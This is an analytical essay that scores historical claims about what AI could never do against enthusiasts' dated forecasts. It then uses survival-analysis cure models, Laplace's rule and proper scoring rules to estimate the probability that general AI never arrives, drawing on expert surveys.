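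| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | Open conversation | Principle | Turing test | Fallen | 2025 | 6 |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Reliable common sense | Status report | Reliability | Standing | – | 6 so far |
| LeCun, 2022 | Learning from text that objects move with a table | Method-bound | A correct answer | Fallen | 2023 | 1 |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024 | Learning human-like behaviour from data | Principle | Human-like | Standing | – | 2 so far |

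The next table removes the weaker kinds of claim one after another. A claim counts as vague if its author named no level of performance or hedged it with words such as "might be" or "hard to imagine". Five testable claims are vague: Dreyfus's claim about riddles and the claims by Pierce, Lighthill, Hut, and Levy and Murnane.

| Claims counted | Total | Fallen | Standing | Untestable | Share fallen |
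|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 69% |
| Without untestable claims | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 79% |
| Also without status reports | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 83% |
| Also without vague claims | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 71% |

The share hardly depends on these exclusions, but some verdicts are open to dispute. A reader who takes Landgrebe and Smith's phrase "full generality" strictly would move their claim from fallen to standing. Others would move van Rooij's claim from standing to fallen, because they think AGI is already here. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that an essay in Nature taking this view confuses high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility.

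### Which claims failed

Four of the eleven fallen barriers don't count against the critics who described them. The ALPAC committee's and Lighthill's forecasts held for the periods they covered, Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess was roughly true in 1965, and Levy and Murnane doubted only that anyone would discover the rules for turning across traffic. The other seven critics' claims turned out to be wrong.

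Bolder claims failed more often. Later events refuted three of the four testable claims of principle, three of the five method-bound claims, one of the three time-bound claims and neither of the two status reports. These numbers are small, and some of this pattern is to be expected, because a claim about all future machines has many more chances to fail than a claim about the next thirty years.

Claims about the current state of AI can also be wrong. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* quotes the AI critic Ed Zitron as saying in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", which was false at the time.

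The median lag is 19 years, but few lags are close to that. Six of the eleven claims fell within 19 years, and the other five took 48 years or more. Those five were made between 1960 and 1972 and fell between 2017 and 2024. Lags look much shorter for recent claims, partly because a claim made in 2019 can't yet have a lag of more than seven years.

The choice of skill level can change a lag more than anything else. Dreyfus also put chess among the activities open to computers "to only a small extent". The lag is three years if he meant amateur chess, and 32 if he meant the world championship, which Simon had promised for 1967 and which Dreyfus noted was "only two years away".

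In six of the eleven cases, the machine gained the capability by learning, which was not what the critic had in mind. Bar-Hillel, the ALPAC committee, and Levy and Murnane were judging rules written by people. Lighthill thought people would have to supply the knowledge, Pierce thought the machine would need a native speaker's understanding, and Dreyfus thought the machine could not be a digital computer.

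Some predictions failed even though the critics were familiar with the method. Kasparov lost to a faster version of the kind of program he had been beating for years. Landgrebe and Smith had discussed machine learning and denied that it could extend to open conversation. LeCun, who had helped to invent modern neural networks, was wrong about what they could learn from text.

### Scoring the enthusiasts

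The same rule applies to people who said that machines *would* do something. The table lists seven of their forecasts, all with dates.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Due | Arrived | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Judges wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | 2025 | 25 |
| Simon, 1957 | World chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 |
| Simon, 1957 | An important new theorem | 1967 | 2026 at the latest | Up to 59 |
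| Gelernter, 1960 | Interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | 2026 at the latest | Up to 63 |
| Licklider, 1960 | Significant speech recognition | 1965 | Late 1970s | More than 10 |
| Simon, 1960 | Any work that a man can do | 1980 | Not yet | 46 so far |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Not yet | 48 so far |

None of the enthusiasts on this list got the date right, though five of the seven things they predicted did eventually happen. As originally worded, their forecasts did worse than the critics' claims, half of which nobody has yet refuted.

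Herbert Gelernter of IBM wrote a program that proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 he recalled that three years earlier most experts had thought no such program would exist by 1960. He added that "hardly an expert will contest" that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. Dreyfus called the number theory forecast the first prediction short-range enough to be "totally discredited" already.

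Gelernter had some reason for optimism. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) reported that the geometry program worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. But the program checked each intermediate statement against a diagram and dropped any that were false in the diagram. It would lose that advantage in number theory, where a program can test statements on small cases, but some false ones hold for every case that anyone has tried. Gelernter had proved the sceptics wrong about an easier problem, and he treated that as evidence about a harder one.

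Simon's 1960 forecast sounds more extreme out of context. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the whole passage, in which Simon wrote that machines would be technically "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. The technical forecast still failed, since robots can't do ordinary housework.

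The mathematician I. J. Good revised his predicted date. In 1962 he guessed 1978, in 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not by 2000, and in 1970 he said 1994, give or take ten years.

These people did not represent the whole field. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. Within 20 years was the answer of 27 percent, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42 percent, correctly said in more than 50.

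Enthusiasts' predictions still miss their dates. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. The paper also lists a forecast that gave a 60 percent chance of an OpenAI "o-series" model solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, though a single miss can't refute a 60 percent forecast. In November 2026, less than a year after the deadline, Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

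Forecasters have also underestimated AI recently. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made that January. By early March, the forecast of how long a software task AI could handle looked too low. The author later decided that another prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, had also proved wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous.

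### Earlier attempts to judge the record

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) made the most careful earlier assessment in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They judged each prediction by what its author wrote at the time, ignoring later reinterpretations, and asked how believable it would have been to readers then.

Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" and usually right for the right reasons. He had foreseen that the optimism about AI would fade, and he had explained why ambiguity and context would cause trouble. Still, they thought a reader in 1965 would have had good reasons to dismiss him, because he was an outsider who contradicted the experts. They thought his main error was to push his predictions to extremes, as when he said that computers were near the limit of what they could do. By 2014 computers could beat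 everyone at chess, produce understandable translations and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, came from leading experts with a sensible research plan. It suggested that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the proposal was far less reliable than Dreyfus's paper, even though it should have looked far more reliable.

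Muehlhauser expected little from Dreyfus but found the 1965 paper largely correct when he read it. He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. On that reading, language models don't refute Dreyfus's claim about riddles, and the number of critics who were wrong drops from seven to six. But that reading doesn't fit Dreyfus's 1965 wording, which ruled out digital computers in general.

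Both assessments give Dreyfus a lot of credit for his diagnosis of the AI of his day, and he deserves it. But they appeared in 2014 and 2016, before language models could solve riddles, so their verdict on his forecasts was bound to be more favorable than a verdict can be today.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to derive testable predictions even from Lucas and Searle. They took from Lucas the weaker claim that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI, and there is little sign of that. Their prediction from Searle was that a team building with brain-like components would be more likely to pass the Turing test than an equally good team using ordinary computers. They said it was too early to judge that prediction. Ordinary computers have since passed a five-minute version of the test, but the comparison was unequal because companies spent vastly more on ordinary computers than on brain-like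 components. Neither philosopher made these predictions himself, so their own claims are still counted as untestable.

The 2014 paper also analyses 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' forecasts and 27 for non-experts', so the experts agreed with one another hardly more than the non-experts did. More than a third of all the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made.

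Scores also depend heavily on who marks the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil credited himself with 127 correct predictions out of 147, or 86 percent. Luu checked the same predictions and put the figure at 7 percent. Armstrong and colleagues split the forecasts for 2009 in one of Kurzweil's books into 172 statements, gave them until 2011 to come true, and had nine volunteers mark them. The volunteers chose "true" or "weakly true" 42 percent of the time.

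### Why the count is biased

People repeat predictions that failed spectacularly and forget the sensible ones. Writers even turned Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess into a forecast. Enthusiasts' remarks were distorted too. In Life magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found obvious errors elsewhere in the article, including the name "Ronald Turing", so the table of enthusiasts omits the quotation.

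Counting everything a critic wrote avoids judging them only by the claims others quote. davegoldblatt describes an attempt to do this in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, which covers 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter between 2022 and 2026. The result was better than his reputation among AI enthusiasts would suggest. But such a count can give a remark about one chatbot the same weight as a claim about the limits of a whole method.

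Marcus's critics and supporters also disagree about what he is claiming when he points out a flaw. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* notes that later versions of GPT quickly fixed most of the flaws he had listed in earlier ones. Marcus agreed that newer versions were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Many of his claims have failed if each example counts as one, but if the examples only illustrate a single claim about reliability, that claim still stands.

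The claims in the table are not independent either. Bar-Hillel influenced Dreyfus, who borrowed his phrase about facts that are "infinite in a pregnant sense". Pierce chaired the ALPAC committee three years before he attacked speech recognition. Of the eleven barriers that fell, eight did so from 2017 onwards, all to neural networks trained on large numbers of examples, so they should not be counted as eight separate defeats for scepticism. Adding Hofstadter's claim about chess would give a twelfth fallen barrier without any new event, because Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov refuted both his claim and one already in the table.

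Waiting may refute a claim that machines will never do something, but it can't confirm one. The reverse is true of enthusiasts' predictions that give no date. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the Dreyfus assessment, wrote that "'never' is testable but 'ever' isn't". In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

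The standing claims may therefore still fall, and the count can change a great deal in a few years. Twelve of the sixteen claims already existed in May 2014, when Armstrong and colleagues finished their paper, and ten of those were testable. Two of the ten, both about chess, had fallen by then, and nine have fallen now. The tenth, Dreyfus's claim about everyday physical tasks, has stood for 54 years. Bar-Hillel's claim about translation had also stood for 54 years in 2014, and it fell about ten years later.

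## How likely it is that general AI never arrives

If machines still lack a capability 54 years after critics declared it beyond them, they may gain it next year or never, and the elapsed time doesn't show which. Similarly, a cancer patient who has gone ten years without a relapse may be cured or may relapse later. In the mid-20th century, statisticians found a formula that accounts for these two possibilities separately, and it also works for AGI.

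### "Not yet" and "never"

Let *p* be the probability that AGI never arrives. Let *S(t)* be the chance of having to wait beyond date *t* if AGI does arrive at some point. The chance that there is no AGI by date *t* is then

p + (1 − p) × S(t)

*A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) credits this formula to medical papers from 1949 and 1952, in which *p* was the share of patients who were cured. *S(t)* starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero, so the total eventually levels off at *p*.

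A wait without AGI should raise *p*, because the wait was certain if AGI never arrives but not if it does. The new probability of never is

p / (p + (1 − p) × S(t))

Suppose someone starts with *p* = 0.2 and thinks that, if AGI is coming at all, the chance of waiting this long was 0.6. Out of 1,000 possible histories, AGI never arrives in 200. In the other 800 it arrives eventually, but in 60 percent of those, or 480, it has not arrived yet. That leaves 680 histories that match what people have seen so far, and AGI never arrives in 200 of them:

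0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.29

The same update is simpler in odds. The odds that general AI never arrives start at 1 to 4, and the wait multiplies them by 1/*S(t)*, about 1.67 here.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this calculation for the real history of AI. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort went into AI research each year and whether anyone had built AGI. In one version, he started with a 20 percent probability that AGI is impossible and treated each year as a trial that might have succeeded. The table shows how much that probability had grown by 2020 for different chances of success in the first year. The middle column follows from his assumptions.

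| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of no AGI by 2020 if it is possible | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 82% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 29% |
| 1 in 50 | 43% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 67% |

Only someone who expected AGI early, as Simon did in 1960, should therefore treat the long wait as strong evidence that AGI is impossible. Even that person should mostly conclude that the timetable was wrong. Davidson tried giving equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and by 2020 the weights had shifted to 17 and 83 percent. He thought the most reasonable first-year chances were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which makes the wait fairly weak evidence that AGI is impossible. Adding the six years since 2020 raises the 29 percent in the table by less than one point.

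We also can't tell "never" from "much later" by waiting. A forecast with *p* = 0.2 and *S* = 0.6 gives a 68 percent chance of no AGI by now, as does one with *p* = 0 and *S* = 0.68. Silva-Resende and colleagues explain that medical studies have the same problem when they end too early. Patients who will relapse later look cured, so the estimate of *p* tends to be too high.

A long quiet spell can be just as misleading. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated 5,000 patients whose risk rose and fell in waves, and none of whom were ever cured. About 55 percent seemed cured when observation stopped during the first lull, and standard statistical tests supported this, but only 25 percent seemed cured when observation continued until the next lull. Speech recognition went through a similar lull in the 2000s.

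Medical researchers can at least compare thousands of patients, but AI has only one history. We therefore can't estimate *p* for AGI by counting past cases, and have to rely on arguments about what might prevent AGI.

### What critics' declarations add

Many intelligent people have said that general AI is impossible, and their saying so is a kind of evidence. Its strength depends on two rates:

odds of never after = odds before × (share of unreachable things that critics call impossible) / (share of reachable things that critics call impossible)

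Critics ruled out championship chess, good translation and open conversation, all of which machines now manage, so the lower rate, the share of achievable capabilities that critics rule out, can't be very small. The record of past claims doesn't give an exact figure, because it omits achievable capabilities that no well-known critic ruled out, such as running a payroll.

The record of past claims gives almost no evidence about the upper rate. Measuring it would require a list of abilities that machines can never have, and no ability in the record has turned out to be one. Other subjects do have confirmed impossibilities. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining perpetual-motion machines and attempts to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a circle using only a ruler and compass. It was right about both, although nobody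 proved that the circle can't be squared until 1882. Critics can therefore recognise an impossible goal before anyone has a proof, but this doesn't show how often critics of AI would.

Anyone who uses the formula has to assume the rates. The table shows the calculation for two cases, both starting from a 20 percent probability that general AI never arrives.

| | Critics who reject most ambitious goals | Critics who are more selective |
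|---|---|---|
| Unreachable things they call impossible | 90% | 90% |
| Reachable things they call impossible | 75% | 30% |
| Multiplier for the odds | 1.2 | 3 |
| New probability of never | 23% | 43% |

Critics have wrongly declared many capabilities beyond machines. That record makes the left-hand column more believable, but it can't rule out the right-hand one.

A bad record makes critics' declarations less informative, but it doesn't turn them into evidence *for* AGI. If critics call everything impossible, they reject reachable and unreachable goals at the same rate, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds that AGI never arrives don't change. The multiplier would fall below 1 only if critics rejected reachable goals more often than unreachable ones. This could happen if critics mostly attack projects that are already making progress, but nobody has shown that they do.

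The number of people who agree also matters. Suppose 100 commentators each have a 3 percent chance of calling some reachable goal impossible, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Hearing that *somebody* thinks AGI is impossible is therefore almost no evidence. Agreement among a large share of experts is more informative, provided they reached that view separately, which critics don't always do. Dreyfus, for example, borrowed from Bar-Hillel. Ten independent critics with a multiplier of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by 58, but if nine of them had copied the tenth, the combined multiplier would still be only 1.5.

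Critics often gave arguments that other people can check, so readers don't need to rely on their declarations. Someone who has found the step where Lucas's argument fails learns little more from the fact that Lucas believed it.

### Whether this barrier will fall because others did

Enthusiasts draw the opposite lesson from the record and say that since past barriers fell, this one will too. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provided a way to put a number on such reasoning. His rule of succession, which he illustrated with the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, says that after *N* successes in *N* trials, the chance of another success is

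(N + 1) / (N + 2)

Eleven of the claimed barriers counted earlier have fallen, and none has proved permanent. The rule then gives a 12/13 chance, or about 92 percent, that the next one will fall.

This number deserves little trust, because a capability leaves the "not yet" group only when a machine achieves it. The count of settled cases would be eleven out of eleven even if machines could never achieve any of the remaining ones.

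The argument has other problems too. AGI needs many capabilities at once, so a machine that gained all but one of them would still fall short. Suppose ten barriers remain, each with a 92 percent chance of falling. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten will fall is only about 45 percent. Essays such as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiply the probabilities of many steps to reach a very low total. In the discussion of that one, a reader objected that success at one step often makes success at another more likely, so the true total is higher than the product. Laplace's rule has this feature built in, because every success raises the estimate for the next one. By the rule, the chance of ten more successes is

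12/13 × 13/14 × … × 21/22 = 12/22 ≈ 55 percent

But shared causes also make the past record weaker evidence. Eight of the eleven barriers fell to large neural networks from 2017 onwards. If those eight count as a single success, the total is four, and the chance that ten more barriers will fall drops to 5/15, or 33 percent. However, one further advance in neural networks might bring down all ten together, in which case the chance for all ten is nearly as high as the chance for one. Reasonable assumptions give anything from 33 to 92 percent, so counting alone doesn't narrow the estimate much.

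If AGI requires many capabilities, that should delay it more than prevent it, because the capabilities can arrive late and still count. Davidson tested a version of his model in which researchers had to reach several separate goals. This change lowered the estimated chance of AGI in the first few decades after 1956 but made little difference to the forecast for 2036.

People also mean different things by AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey that asked researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2047 for every task, but only in 2116 for every *occupation*. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. If a change of wording can move the date by 69 years, it can also change the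 estimated probability that AGI never arrives, so anyone who forecasts "never" has to say exactly what they are ruling out.

The enthusiasts' argument is most convincing when it rests on the critics' reasons rather than a count of fallen barriers. Critics argued, for example, that people would have to write all the rules or enter all the knowledge by hand. Such claims were also reasons to doubt that AGI was possible, and they turned out to be wrong, so anyone who relied on them should now give a lower *p*. The human brain is better evidence against impossibility than any number of fallen barriers, because it is a physical object that already has general intelligence. Dreyfus, Searle and Penrose all allowed that people might one day build something with similar powers, though not an ordinary computer.

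### Four routes to never

Putter and Andersen dislike the formula that separates cured patients from the rest, because it leaves out what happens to patients who never relapse. Their example is a group of 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. Patients over 30 were much more likely to die without relapsing, but a model that ignored those deaths made them look slightly more likely to be cured.

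AGI could also fail to arrive for several different reasons, and a single figure for *p* lumps them together:

- **Impossibility.** No machine that people could build would have the abilities.
- **Impractical cost.** People could build such a machine, but it would always cost too much.
- **Catastrophe.** Some disaster ends AI research for good before anyone builds AGI.
- **A lasting ban.** Governments forbid AGI, and the ban holds everywhere and permanently.

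The record of past claims bears directly on impossibility, because it shows which reasons for it have failed.

The record of past objections is only partial evidence on whether cost could prevent AGI. Cheaper computing and better methods overcame the ALPAC committee's objection to the price of machine translation and Lighthill's worry about the combinatorial explosion. But some things that are possible never become practical. In 1980 physicists in California turned a tiny amount of bismuth into gold, but the process cost far more than the gold was worth. Whether cost can prevent AGI also depends on the definition. The one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows a machine to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour, so a machine that could do everything at ten times the cost would not count.

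Critics' mistakes about chess and translation are not evidence about whether a catastrophe or a ban will prevent general AI. A catastrophe would have to be extreme to prevent it forever, since survivors could restart the research. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Even a disaster many times larger would not end AI research by itself, though governments might respond by banning the research.

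Most bans would also delay AGI rather than prevent it. If a worldwide ban has a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and a 13 percent chance of lasting two. A ban that eventually fails raises *S(t)*, the chance of a long wait, but not *p*, the chance that AGI never arrives.

Delay gives the other routes more time to operate. Suppose AGI is possible and affordable, with a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year, and that there is a 0.3 percent chance each year of a catastrophe or ban that stops it permanently. The chance that it never arrives is then about

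0.3 / (3 + 0.3) ≈ 9 percent

If the yearly chance of arrival were 0.5 percent, the chance that AGI never arrives would be 0.3/0.8, or about 38 percent, even though AGI would be just as possible as before. Although these rates are invented, someone who thinks AGI is centuries away should also give a higher probability that it never arrives, unless they think permanent bans and catastrophes are extremely unlikely.

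### What experts have said about "never"

In 2006 Dartmouth College held an anniversary conference for its 1956 meeting on AI. The organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 (41 percent) chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". The wording probably increased the number of "never" answers, since some people count consciousness or emotion as an aspect of intelligence.

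Müller and Bostrom (2016) published those results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with the results of their own 2012–2013 survey of 170 people. They asked respondents for the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that machines could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. For each probability, respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year.

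Someone who ticks "never" at the 90 percent level thinks the chance will never reach 90 percent, and so puts *p* above 10 percent. The other two levels work the same way.

| Level | Share who ticked "never" | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | *p* above 90% |
| 50% | 4.1% | *p* above 50% |
| 90% | 16.5% | *p* above 10% |

By this reading, more than 80 percent of the respondents put *p* at 10 percent or less, and the average *p* was somewhere between 4 and 18 percent. But some people may have answered carelessly. On another question, 17.8 percent ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", and anyone who believed that should have ticked "never" at all three levels. The sample was also unusual, because many respondents had attended a conference on building AGI.

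Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. Their median date for a 90 percent chance of general AI, 2075, therefore covers only respondents who thought the chance would ever get that high. If they had counted "never" as later than any date, the median would have been later than 2075.

Grace and colleagues kept answers of "never" but replaced them with 100 million years. They then fitted each person's answers with a smooth curve that always reaches 100 percent eventually. Because of this method, the combined forecast includes no chance that general AI never arrives, whatever the 2,778 researchers said.

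In both surveys, respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, though Grace and colleagues set this condition only in their question about tasks. That assumption excludes most catastrophes, and probably a worldwide ban, so the main remaining reasons general AI might never arrive are that it is impossible or costs too much.

The researchers' judgement about particular abilities was not very reliable either. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis three years after the survey.

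The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only current methods, so the answers do not show how many respondents think AGI will never arrive.

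In the central estimate of his 2021 forecast, Davidson gave an initial weight of 10 percent to AGI being impossible, a figure he chose by intuition. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and the chance by 2100 at 20 percent. Most of the remaining 80 percent was for AGI arriving after 2100.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, and he calculated that if there was still no AGI at the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent. That might be reasonable for someone who knew nothing of AI's progress since 1956, but machines have learned to converse, write software and prove theorems, and their progress is much better evidence. He also suggested that listing goals as central to other sciences as AGI is to AI, and counting how many of them scientists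 achieved, would help to estimate *p* directly.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, within a set cost limit. The median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts) both put the chance at 80 percent. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

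People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leave out the assumption that AGI will eventually arrive. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent (an 80 percent chance that it ever arrives, times a 50 percent chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does), and the chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

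The remaining 20 percent covers "after 2100", "never", and the possibility that the panel never agrees. In the notation used here, *p* + (1 − *p*) × S(2100) = 0.2. If *p* is 5 percent, an AGI that does eventually arrive has about a 16 percent chance of arriving after 2100. If *p* is 15 percent, that chance is about 6 percent. The forecast is consistent with either value, but not with a *p* above 20 percent.

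The experts' dates may also be too late. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best models would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Faster progress suggests AGI will come earlier, but it reduces *p* only to the extent that it leaves less time for a catastrophe or a ban, or makes it less plausible that AGI is impossible.

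### Scoring a forecast while the outcome is open

No one can ever confirm a forecast that AGI will never arrive, but statisticians can still score it by counting "not yet" as the outcome so far. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this fairly. One of its scores is a penalty of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to AGI not having arrived by now.

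| Forecast | Probability of no AGI by now | Penalty so far |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will certainly never arrive | 100% | 0 |
| *p* = 0.2, *S* = 0.6 | 68% | 0.39 |
| *p* = 0, *S* = 0.68 | 68% | 0.39 |
| AGI is 95% likely to have arrived by now | 5% | 3.00 |

An overconfident enthusiast scores very badly, as Simon would have. Someone who is certain that AGI will never arrive has a perfect score and will keep it unless AGI arrives, so a perfect score now is no sign that the forecast is right.

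If AGI arrives, a forecaster who gave "never" a probability of *p* receives an extra penalty of −ln(1 − *p*) compared with someone who gave "never" no chance and had the same relative odds for each arrival date. The extra penalty is 0.22 for *p* = 0.2, 4.6 for *p* = 0.99, and infinite for *p* = 1. A critic who thinks AGI is very unlikely therefore has a good reason to give "never" 99 percent instead of 100 percent.

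The two middle forecasts in the table have the same penalty, although they disagree completely about the chance that general AI never arrives. Jonkers and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, because any fair score of this kind treats everything after the present as a single outcome. A score can reward honest probabilities only for dates that have already passed.

Critics and enthusiasts can therefore test each other best on dated forecasts. A critic might give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2035, and an enthusiast 70 percent. A simple way to score them is to square the difference between each forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if AGI arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't. The critic's penalty is 0.01 and the enthusiast's 0.49 if AGI doesn't arrive, and 0.81 and 0.09 if it does. They also need to agree in advance on who will decide whether AGI has arrived. The Forecasting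 Research Institute left that to a majority of its panel, so people can score its forecast even if they still disagree about what AGI means.
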